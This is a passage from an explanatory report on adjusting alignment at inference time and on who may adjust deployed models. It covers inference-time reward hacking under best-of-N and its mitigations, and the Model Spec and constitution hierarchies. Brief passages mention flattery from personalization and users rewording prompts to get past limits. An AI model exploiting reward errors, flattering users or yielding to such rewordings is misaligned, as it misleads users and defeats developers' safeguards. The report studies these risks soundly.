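*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary prompting wasn't enough to make models follow complex safety policies reliably. The researchers trained models on AI-generated comparisons covering many policies, so that the models would learn to follow new ones at test time. Experts could then label whether answers follow the policy, instead of labeling data to train a separate model for each version of the policy.

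OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in 2025, also take a written policy as input at run time, but they classify content instead of writing a chatbot's answers. They could check a model's answer against a hospital's rules before a patient sees it, though this would require another model call.

Shi and colleagues argue that prompts give imprecise control over how much weight each goal gets. The instruction "Be slightly more cautious" doesn't define a trade-off, and two models may interpret it differently. An expert can use a prompt for a rule she can write down, and numerical weights when she can recognise the right balance but not describe it.

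### Comparing the controls

| Method | What the team adjusts | What it must train beforehand | Cost per answer | Is the effect predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRa | Overall strength | One aligned model | About double | Fairly, up to the trained strength; less so beyond it |
| Zhu and colleagues' extra layer | Overall strength | One added layer | About double | Partly; follow-up replies got worse |
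| Multi-objective decoding | Weight on each goal | One model per goal | One model pass per goal, per token | In theory for rewards; mixed on other tests |
| Rewarded soups | Weight on each goal | One model per goal | One ordinary model | No general guarantee |
| PARM | Weight on each goal | One reward model for all mixes | The main model plus a reward model | Better than GenARM, on average |
| LARA with best-of-N | Limit on average harm | A helpfulness model and a harm model | N answers, plus scoring | Yes for the harm model's average score |
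| Activation steering | Amount of a trait | Nothing, but it needs contrasting examples | Almost unchanged | Only by testing |
| Policy in the prompt | Written rules | Nothing, or training to follow policies | A longer prompt | Depends on how well the model follows the policy |

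## What happens when the reward learned from few labels is wrong?

When a learned reward is wrong, optimizing a model against it usually improves the answers at first and then makes them worse, because optimization favours the answers that the reward overrates. With fewer labels, the decline tends to start sooner. Several methods limit the damage, but a team still needs some trusted labels to choose their settings.

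### How selection finds the mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's answers leave out a dangerous drug interaction, and the reward model gives these answers its highest scores. Best-of-N then returns one of these bad answers whenever its N samples include one. The table also assumes that the reward model ranks all the other answers correctly, that their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a bad answer has a quality of 0.

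| Answers sampled (N) | Chance of returning a bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

The reward model's own score rises in every row. If the fault affected only 0.1% of answers, quality would peak at 31 samples instead of about 10, so making the fault ten times rarer only about triples the number of samples that can be drawn before quality starts to fall.

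Fifty comparisons, with 100 answers between them, have a 37% chance of missing the 1% fault entirely.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Ordinary random error wouldn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the reward model's error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, selecting more strongly for high scores still improves quality, on average by half as much as the scores suggest. Quality falls only if large errors are especially common among the highest-scoring answers, as they are in the table.

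### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues' gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. For best-of-N, the gain in true quality followed

$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000.

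Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\ln d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the reference model for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised true quality and reduced over-optimization. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, but one pass over four times as much data was much better. The experiments used GPT-3 models from 2022, so 2,000 isn't a reliable minimum for today's models.

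Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. They tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

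The formula has two parts because two things limit the gain. First, comparisons can't identify an answer better than the best one they cover, and the best of $M$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ standard deviations above average. Second, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Once $K$ passes $\ln M$, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

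By this formula, 100,000 comparisons support less than twice the KL divergence that 500 do (11.5 against 6.2). But the full theory multiplies $M$ by the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If that share is one in a hundred, the larger dataset supports over four times as much (6.9 against 1.6). Having few labels therefore matters most when each label gives little information about other questions.

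### When best-of-N is nearly optimal

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses best-of-N using two quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers (the root of the mean squared error). The second, $C$, measures how well the reference model covers a better target policy. For each answer, it takes the ratio of the answer's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model, then averages over the target's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

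$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by N.

If $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both terms equal 0.1 at $N = 100$. At 10,000 samples the second term is 1, the whole range of the reward. The paper proves that on some problems the loss itself, not just the bound, grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

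No method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, or about 0.03 in this example. Best-of-N can come close to that limit if the target makes no single answer much more likely than the reference model does. N also has to be close to the largest ratio of the target's probability for an answer to the reference model's, up to a logarithmic factor. Mathematics problems can meet the condition on the target when every correct answer counts equally and the reference model finds correct answers often enough. The condition is stricter than a low average ratio, because it fails whenever some of the target's answers are extremely rare under the reference model.

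### A pessimistic alternative

In best-of-N, the number of samples also determines how strongly the method favours high rewards. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It multiplies each answer's probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r - t}{b}\right),$$

where $b$ sets the level of caution and $t$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward, while the usual reweighting grows exponentially.

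In the earlier example, three answers had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $b = 1$, the pessimistic rule multiplies these probabilities by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which gives 30%, 45% and 25%. If the model also wrote a nonsense answer 0.01% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scored it 10, the exponential rule at $w = 1$ would return the nonsense 51% of the time, and the pessimistic rule would return it 0.1% of the time.

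To apply the rule, the method samples N answers and uses them to estimate $t$. It then goes through sampled answers, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate without favouring high rewards more strongly.

With the right $b$, about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times the smallest that any method can guarantee. If the reward's error doubles, $b$ should double too. In practice, a team knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$. For any fixed $b$, once there are enough samples, adding more can't push quality below a fixed floor.

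The table shows results for Mistral 7B on school mathematics, as the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 answers | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (1.4B) | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-based (2B) | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-based (3B) | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +64% | +53% |

Pessimism prevented harm from the weakest reward model but lost some of the benefit of the strongest one. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $b$ for each case but fixed N at 8,192 samples for best-of-N. When they chose N well too, the methods performed similarly.

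*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) introduces another pessimistic method. On the same mathematics benchmark, the method's accuracy kept improving as N grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

### Can a few trusted labels show where to stop?

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, chooses N for best-of-N using answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score. It ranks the answers by proxy score. To predict the average quality at any N, it weights the same trusted scores by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is an answer's percentile in that ranking. It picks the N at which predicted quality stops rising. For soft best-of-N, it chooses the alignment strength $w$ in a similar way. At the best $w$, a higher proxy score no longer correlates with higher true quality among the answers soft best-of-N returns.

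They tested this with small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise. Where over-optimization occurred, the right settings reached the peak and avoided the decline. But they had about 10 million trusted scores from another reward model, covering 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that good settings exist, but not that a few expert labels are enough to find them.

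Reusing one set of labels for every N in best-of-N sampling becomes unreliable as N grows, because only the highest-ranked answer is returned. At N = 64, labeling 200 random answers is about as useful as labeling six answers that best-of-64 returned.

Labeling the returned answers directly is more efficient. In the first table, best-of-16 returns a bad answer 15% of the time and best-of-64 47% of the time. About 30 labels at each setting are usually enough to detect that difference. Distinguishing best-of-10 from best-of-16 would take about 600 labels at each setting, but their average quality differs by only 0.02, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. A few dozen labels can therefore prevent us from going far past the best number of samples, though they can't identify that number exactly. Ye and Benton used a similar check during training, with an AI model as the expert.

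Testing best-of-N sampling at a higher N than the team plans to use can also reveal rare faults. If 0.1% of ordinary answers have a fault and the reward model rates those answers highest, best-of-64 returns a faulty answer 6% of the time. If the team labels 50 best-of-64 answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one is faulty, compared with 18% if it labels 200 ordinary answers.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, which would make the search easier. For best-of-N, this holds if quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top, but not for every reward. Suppose the bottom half of answers in the proxy's ranking are bad, the next 45% are good, the next 4.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. The chance of returning a good answer is 45% with one sample, rises to 76% with four, falls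 to 13% with 50 and rises again to 86% with 2,000. A team should therefore test several values of N instead of assuming that the first peak is the only one.

### Pooling and capping rewards

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adjusts how much to trust the reference model as well as the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{a} \times \exp\big(w\,r(x,y)\big).$$

Raising $a$ above 1 favours answers that are already likely under the reference model. The method can also combine several language models or reward models, each with its own weight. It chooses the weights that give the best trusted scores on a calibration set, and a weight can be negative if a model is reliably wrong.

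In one test, the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model an artificial reward for multiple-choice science questions and varied how often the reward was right. They set the weights using 200 questions. As the reward got worse, accuracy fell back toward the 63% to 66% the model scored on its own, instead of continuing to fall with the reward's accuracy. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, a negative weight made its mistakes useful.

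In another test, they pooled four small language models to choose among up to 200 answers to each school mathematics problem. When Gemma-3-1B generated the answers, the pool reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the strongest version of best-of-N. The pool did no better than best-of-N when Phi-3.5-mini, the best of the four models, generated them.

This test also used 200 calibration questions, but each could have up to 200 sampled answers. Software could mark every answer against the known solutions. On open-ended questions, an expert might have to judge as many as 40,000 answers.

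Pooling also helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In the paper's simplified analysis, $m$ equally reliable models whose errors have correlation $\eta$ are equivalent to $m/(1 + \eta(m-1))$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. Reward models trained on the same few expert labels probably have strongly correlated errors.

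Reward shaping changes the reward before using it to steer the model. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give every answer above a threshold the maximum reward $B$ and every answer below it zero. They prove that, among rewards between zero and $B$, a threshold reward of this kind gives the highest average score on the original reward. The best threshold differs between prompts and equals the steered model's average score. Their method estimates this threshold from ten sampled answers and, in practice, replaces the sharp step with a smooth curve.

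The cap limits how far one mistaken score can shift the model. No answer can become more than $\exp(wB)$ times as likely. If $wB = 3$, the nonsense answer in the earlier example could rise from 0.01% to at most 0.2%. The cap doesn't correct the mistake, though, and the nonsense answer still gets the full reward.

Wang and colleagues also use shaping to overcome a bias in the reference model. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Ordinary reweighting at $w = 1$ raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%, while shaped rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. With only two answers, the shaping has the same effect as tripling $w$, so it helps only if the reward is right about which answer is better.

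In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 rated the shaped method's answers as good as or better than the unshaped method's 67% of the time. Two equally good methods would also score 67% if a third of comparisons were ties, so the figure alone doesn't show a clear improvement. The researchers also chose $w$ by looking for the best result before over-optimization began, so shaping doesn't remove the need to find a stopping point.

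### What can labels teach without a good reward?

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when labels alone are enough to learn to choose good answers, without assuming that a good reward model already exists. In their setting, every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the reference model gives acceptable answers at least some fixed share of the time. The learner sees prompts with several labelled answers each, then has to pick an acceptable answer from several samples for a new prompt.

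Whether this is possible depends on which reward functions could be the true one. Take $d$ comparisons, each with a prompt and two answers. Suppose that for each of the $2^d$ ways to choose the winners, some possible reward function accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. Labels on some of these comparisons then can't rule out either result for the others. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set exists.

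Three versions of the drug question show what different values mean.

- **Zero.** "Ask a pharmacist" is acceptable for every pair of drugs, while "You can take both" is acceptable for some pairs, with no pattern. The learner needs no labels. It picks "Ask a pharmacist" whenever that answer appears among the samples. If it doesn't appear in many samples, the other answer is almost certainly acceptable.
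- **One.** Either the cautious answer is always right and the frank one always wrong, or the reverse. A single label comparing the two settles every future question.
- **Infinite.** There is no limit to the number of drug pairs, exactly one of "safe" and "unsafe" is right for each, and there is no pattern. After 1,000 labels, the answer for a new pair is still a coin flip.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. Enough labels can then make the chance of choosing an unacceptable answer as small as desired, which no fixed number of labels can guarantee if the dimension is infinite. The number of labels their method needs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

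Their method learns to recognise the acceptable answer in a pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. It then compares all the samples with one another and picks the one with the most wins. If it judges every such pair correctly, each acceptable answer beats every unacceptable one, so the winner is acceptable.

The first drug example shows that choosing an acceptable answer can be much easier than learning a reward. Predicting whether "You can take both" is acceptable would require a label for every pair of drugs. A reward learned from fewer labels might wrongly accept that answer for a new pair, and best-of-N could then return it. Pessimism works here but fails in other examples, where no sampled answer is acceptable under every reward function that fits the labels.

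The theory assumes that labels are yes-or-no and contain no mistakes, and it leaves comparisons of degree as an open problem. It also gives no way to measure the alignment dimension of doctors' standards. But it suggests that an expert can reduce the labelling needed by ruling out whole classes of reward functions, for example with a rubric.

### How much strength can an uncertain reward support?

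The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a team with few labels should reduce the alignment strength. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a strength of $w$ moves the model by a KL divergence of $w^2\sigma^2/2$. Setting this equal to $\ln M$ gives

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln M}}{\sigma}.$$

A team with 500 comparisons could then use about 73% of the strength that 100,000 comparisons would support. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the figure falls to about 48%. Best-of-N needs a larger cut in N, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. By their bounds, 200 times fewer comparisons reduces the useful number of samples by a factor of 14 to 200.

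The pessimistic analysis implies a larger reduction in strength. If the reward's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a team with a quarter of the labels needs twice the penalty. The two theories rest on different assumptions, and neither gives a setting that a team could use without testing. But both imply that the setting should be weaker when the reward is less certain.

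The right strength also varies between questions. A reward may be accurate on common cold remedies, where it has many labels, and unreliable on rare drug interactions, where it has few. A single setting will be too strong for the drug interactions or too weak for the cold remedies, so a team could use a lower strength for the kinds of question with the fewest labels.

Turning the reward down only protects against errors in the reward. If the reference model itself gives dangerous advice, a lower setting makes that advice more common, and the team needs a better reward or a better reference model.

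## Who should be able to adjust a deployed model, and within what limits?

Organisations and users have a strong claim to adjust a model's tone, detail and frankness, but a much weaker one to loosen the limits that protect other people. OpenAI and Anthropic both make roughly the same distinction. But their rules only bind people who use a model through a product, since anyone who runs a model themselves can change it directly.

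### The case for adjustment

A model with one set of weights and no settings gives everyone the same compromise, so a nurse who needs an exact maximum dose gets the same cautious answer as a worried teenager.

The PRISM alignment project shows how much people's preferences differ. It collected feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries as they talked with more than 20 language models. Its samples from the United Kingdom and the United States match the census, whereas early datasets mostly came from a narrow group of crowdworkers. Bose and colleagues predicted new participants' choices better with rewards adapted to each person's earlier choices than with a single reward model. Those earlier choices wouldn't have helped if everyone wanted the same things and differed only through carelessness.

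PRISM is weaker evidence about countries. It has an average of 20 people per country, and probably fewer outside the two with representative samples.

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that models should be able to represent several moral views, because ordinary rewards reflect only average preferences. Their method takes a profile with a number from 0 to 1 for each of six values, such as care, fairness and authority. A language model scores each possible answer on the same values, and the method picks the answer whose scores are closest to the profile.

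Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for authority, while B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user who wants care at 1 and authority at 0 gets A, and a user with the opposite profile gets B. A model set to their average, 0.5 on both, picks B because it is slightly closer (a distance of 0.45, against 0.50 for A). The first user then gets B, which is 1.14 away from her profile, even though A is only 0.22 away.

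Even in this research, averaging hides some disagreement. Three annotators judged each answer in the moral benchmark, and opposite judgments cancel out. If one annotator thinks an answer supports loyalty, another thinks it violates loyalty and the third sees no connection, the answer scores 0.5, the same as an answer unrelated to loyalty.

The best reply to the pluralists is that people may disagree less about rules than about particular answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that over 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. But general rules are easy to agree on. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to the latest version's five values, and that these values frequently conflict. For example, two doctors who both believe in honesty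 and care can still disagree about telling a frightened patient her odds.

### The case against wide adjustment

Pluralism alone doesn't limit how a model can be adjusted. Adams and colleagues allow a profile with care set to 0, and their scoring prompt describes a low-care answer as one that demonstrates harm. A perfectly steerable model given this profile would choose that answer.

Flattery is a risk even without personal settings. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users to make it less flattering, according to the company's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Personalization gives a model more opportunity to tell users what they want to hear. If a patient wrongly believes that herbal remedies never interact with drugs and prefers answers that agree, a personalized reward model will learn to score those answers higher.

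OpenAI separates how a model speaks from what it presents as true. In one example from the October 2026 Spec, a user who has said he is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give him both sides' arguments. He can ask for a partisan view, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't infer that request from what he seems to want to hear. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

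Personalization can also protect people unequally. If a model gives franker answers to people who write like doctors, it may drop a warning for a patient who has read a lot about her illness and keep it for a nurse writing in her second language. A developer could check for this by asking the model the same medical questions under different user profiles. About 430 answers under each profile would be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 90% in the share of answers that include a warning.

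Finally, any control that can strengthen a model's alignment can also weaken it. Supporters of adjustment can reply that a developer can set a minimum that no user can lower. Whether that is enough depends on who sets the minimum and whether users can get around it.

### Who chose the experts?

When a few experts supply the labels, their judgments become the default for everyone. This is easiest to defend on questions of fact. Most people wouldn't think to include a warning about potassium in a medical rubric, so a public vote would be a poor way to write one. But a pharmacist's training doesn't settle whether an adult should get a plain answer to a dangerous question.

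The developer usually chooses the experts and writes the rules they apply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of employees have written parts of the Spec, anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve them. The public can send comments but has no vote. OpenAI itself holds that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

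OpenAI's defence is that it leaves most choices to developers and users. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. But as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out, whoever controls the top level can change the other rules. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override.

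Anthropic faces the same objection. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany credits the company with being open about its rules, including the uncomfortable point that its own interests generally come before its customers'.

Adding more experts doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose three doctors rank three ways to answer a question about a dose.

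| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Plain number | Number with a warning | Referral |
| Doctor 2 | Number with a warning | Referral | Plain number |
| Doctor 3 | Referral | Plain number | Number with a warning |

Two of the three doctors prefer the plain number to the warning, two prefer the warning to the referral, and two prefer the referral to the plain number. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same reward. Training then leaves the answers at the probabilities the reference model gave them, so the votes have no effect. Someone has to pick one doctor's ranking or let each clinic choose.

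*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to gather feedback on subjective values efficiently and without bias.

### What developers currently allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 update left the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

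| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec | Nobody in a conversation | Don't contribute to catastrophic risks |
| System | The Spec or OpenAI's own messages | OpenAI | Extra rules based on a user's age |
| Developer | Companies that build on the model, and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can change the defaults | A company's rules for its own app |
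| User | People using the model, and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can explicitly change the defaults | Be truthful and objective |
| Guideline | The Spec | Developers and users, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing, but truthfulness can change only if the user explicitly requests it, so that it doesn't drift unnoticed. In ChatGPT, personalization can't override anything above the guideline level.

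Anthropic published the current constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It has a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026), but otherwise relies more on the model's judgment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's reason is that models need to apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically.

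Operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build on Claude, can adjust its tone, restrict it to certain topics, or allow explicit content on suitable platforms. They can pass these permissions on to users but can't give users more authority than operators have. Anthropic also gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and these guidelines should never conflict with Claude's constitution.

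### A clinic that wants plain doses

Suppose a clinic builds an assistant for its nurses and tells the model to give exact doses without referring them to a pharmacist.

Under OpenAI's rules, this is a developer instruction. It overrides any default preference for a referral, and it conflicts with a root rule only if an answer would contribute to serious harm. If the clinic also forbids answers that give doses for children, a nurse can't lift that restriction, because her instructions rank below the clinic's. She can still ask for a table instead of a paragraph.

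A patient who asks the same question in ChatGPT has no clinic vouching for her. She can explicitly ask for plain figures, but an interest in medicine shown in earlier conversations shouldn't remove any protection above the guideline level.

In a similar case, Anthropic's constitution lets Claude give more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses if there is good evidence that she is a doctor, while keeping in mind that she may be pretending. The clinic's instructions and a staff login would provide such evidence. Even so, the clinic couldn't stop Claude from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

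Detailed rules and judgment would probably lead to the same answer for the nurse on an ordinary shift. The answers are more likely to differ if she asks something the clinic never considered, such as how much of a drug would be fatal. Detailed rules make the response easier to predict and audit, while judgment can account for details the rules don't cover.

Neither approach makes the dose correct. OpenAI lists wrong medication dosages as a separate kind of risk from harmful instructions, and letting a model speak frankly does not reduce it. In November 2026, the company began offering healthcare versions of its models that can search a medical index and cite what they find. It says in its release notes that these don't replace professional judgment. A clinic that removes the referral to a pharmacist also removes a check, so it needs better evidence that the doses are right.

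### Running the model yourself

These levels of authority work because a company has trained the model to follow them and controls the computers that run it. When the clinic uses the model through a product, it can change only the instructions and settings that the company offers. Changing how the model selects each token, or changing its weights, normally requires control of the model. A company could let customers adjust alignment strength, but only within a range it had tested.

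The developer can't enforce its limits on an openly released model. Anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the ranking of instructions or train the model to disregard it, and the developer can't take the weights back. The developer therefore needs to test what the model can do with its limits removed, as well as how it behaves by default.

A clinic that runs an open-weight model can keep patient data on its own computers, fit the model to its specialists' standards, and avoid changes in behaviour when a supplier updates its rules. Much of the research on adjusting alignment also depends on open models such as Qwen and Llama. These benefits justify open release most easily when the worst harm people could do with the model is little greater than what they can already do without it. If the model could substantially help with a biological attack, the clinic's convenience would be a weak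 reason to release the weights.

### Which disputes can testing settle?

Whether models stay within their limits is an empirical question. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. It has published a set of tests to measure how well they follow it, and interprets the results as broad improvement over time. In *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, an ITPro columnist doubts that the constitution does much to keep Claude's answers safe or even predictable.

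If a model keeps to a limit in all 300 trials of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, someone who tries 100 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting past the limit. A useful test has to cover each setting that customers can choose and include people who keep trying.

Whether personalization reinforces mistakes is also a factual question, as is whether doctors and nurses make fewer errors with franker answers. Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. The model checks with him and places the order if he confirms. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. An experiment could measure how often people regret such orders, but it couldn't determine whether the earlier request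 should outrank the later one.

The clinic's choice involves both a factual question and a value judgment. Suppose a trial found that plain doses saved each nurse ten minutes a day and caused one extra medication error a year. Someone would still have to decide whether the time saved justified the extra error, and the patients who would suffer from the errors don't choose the setting.
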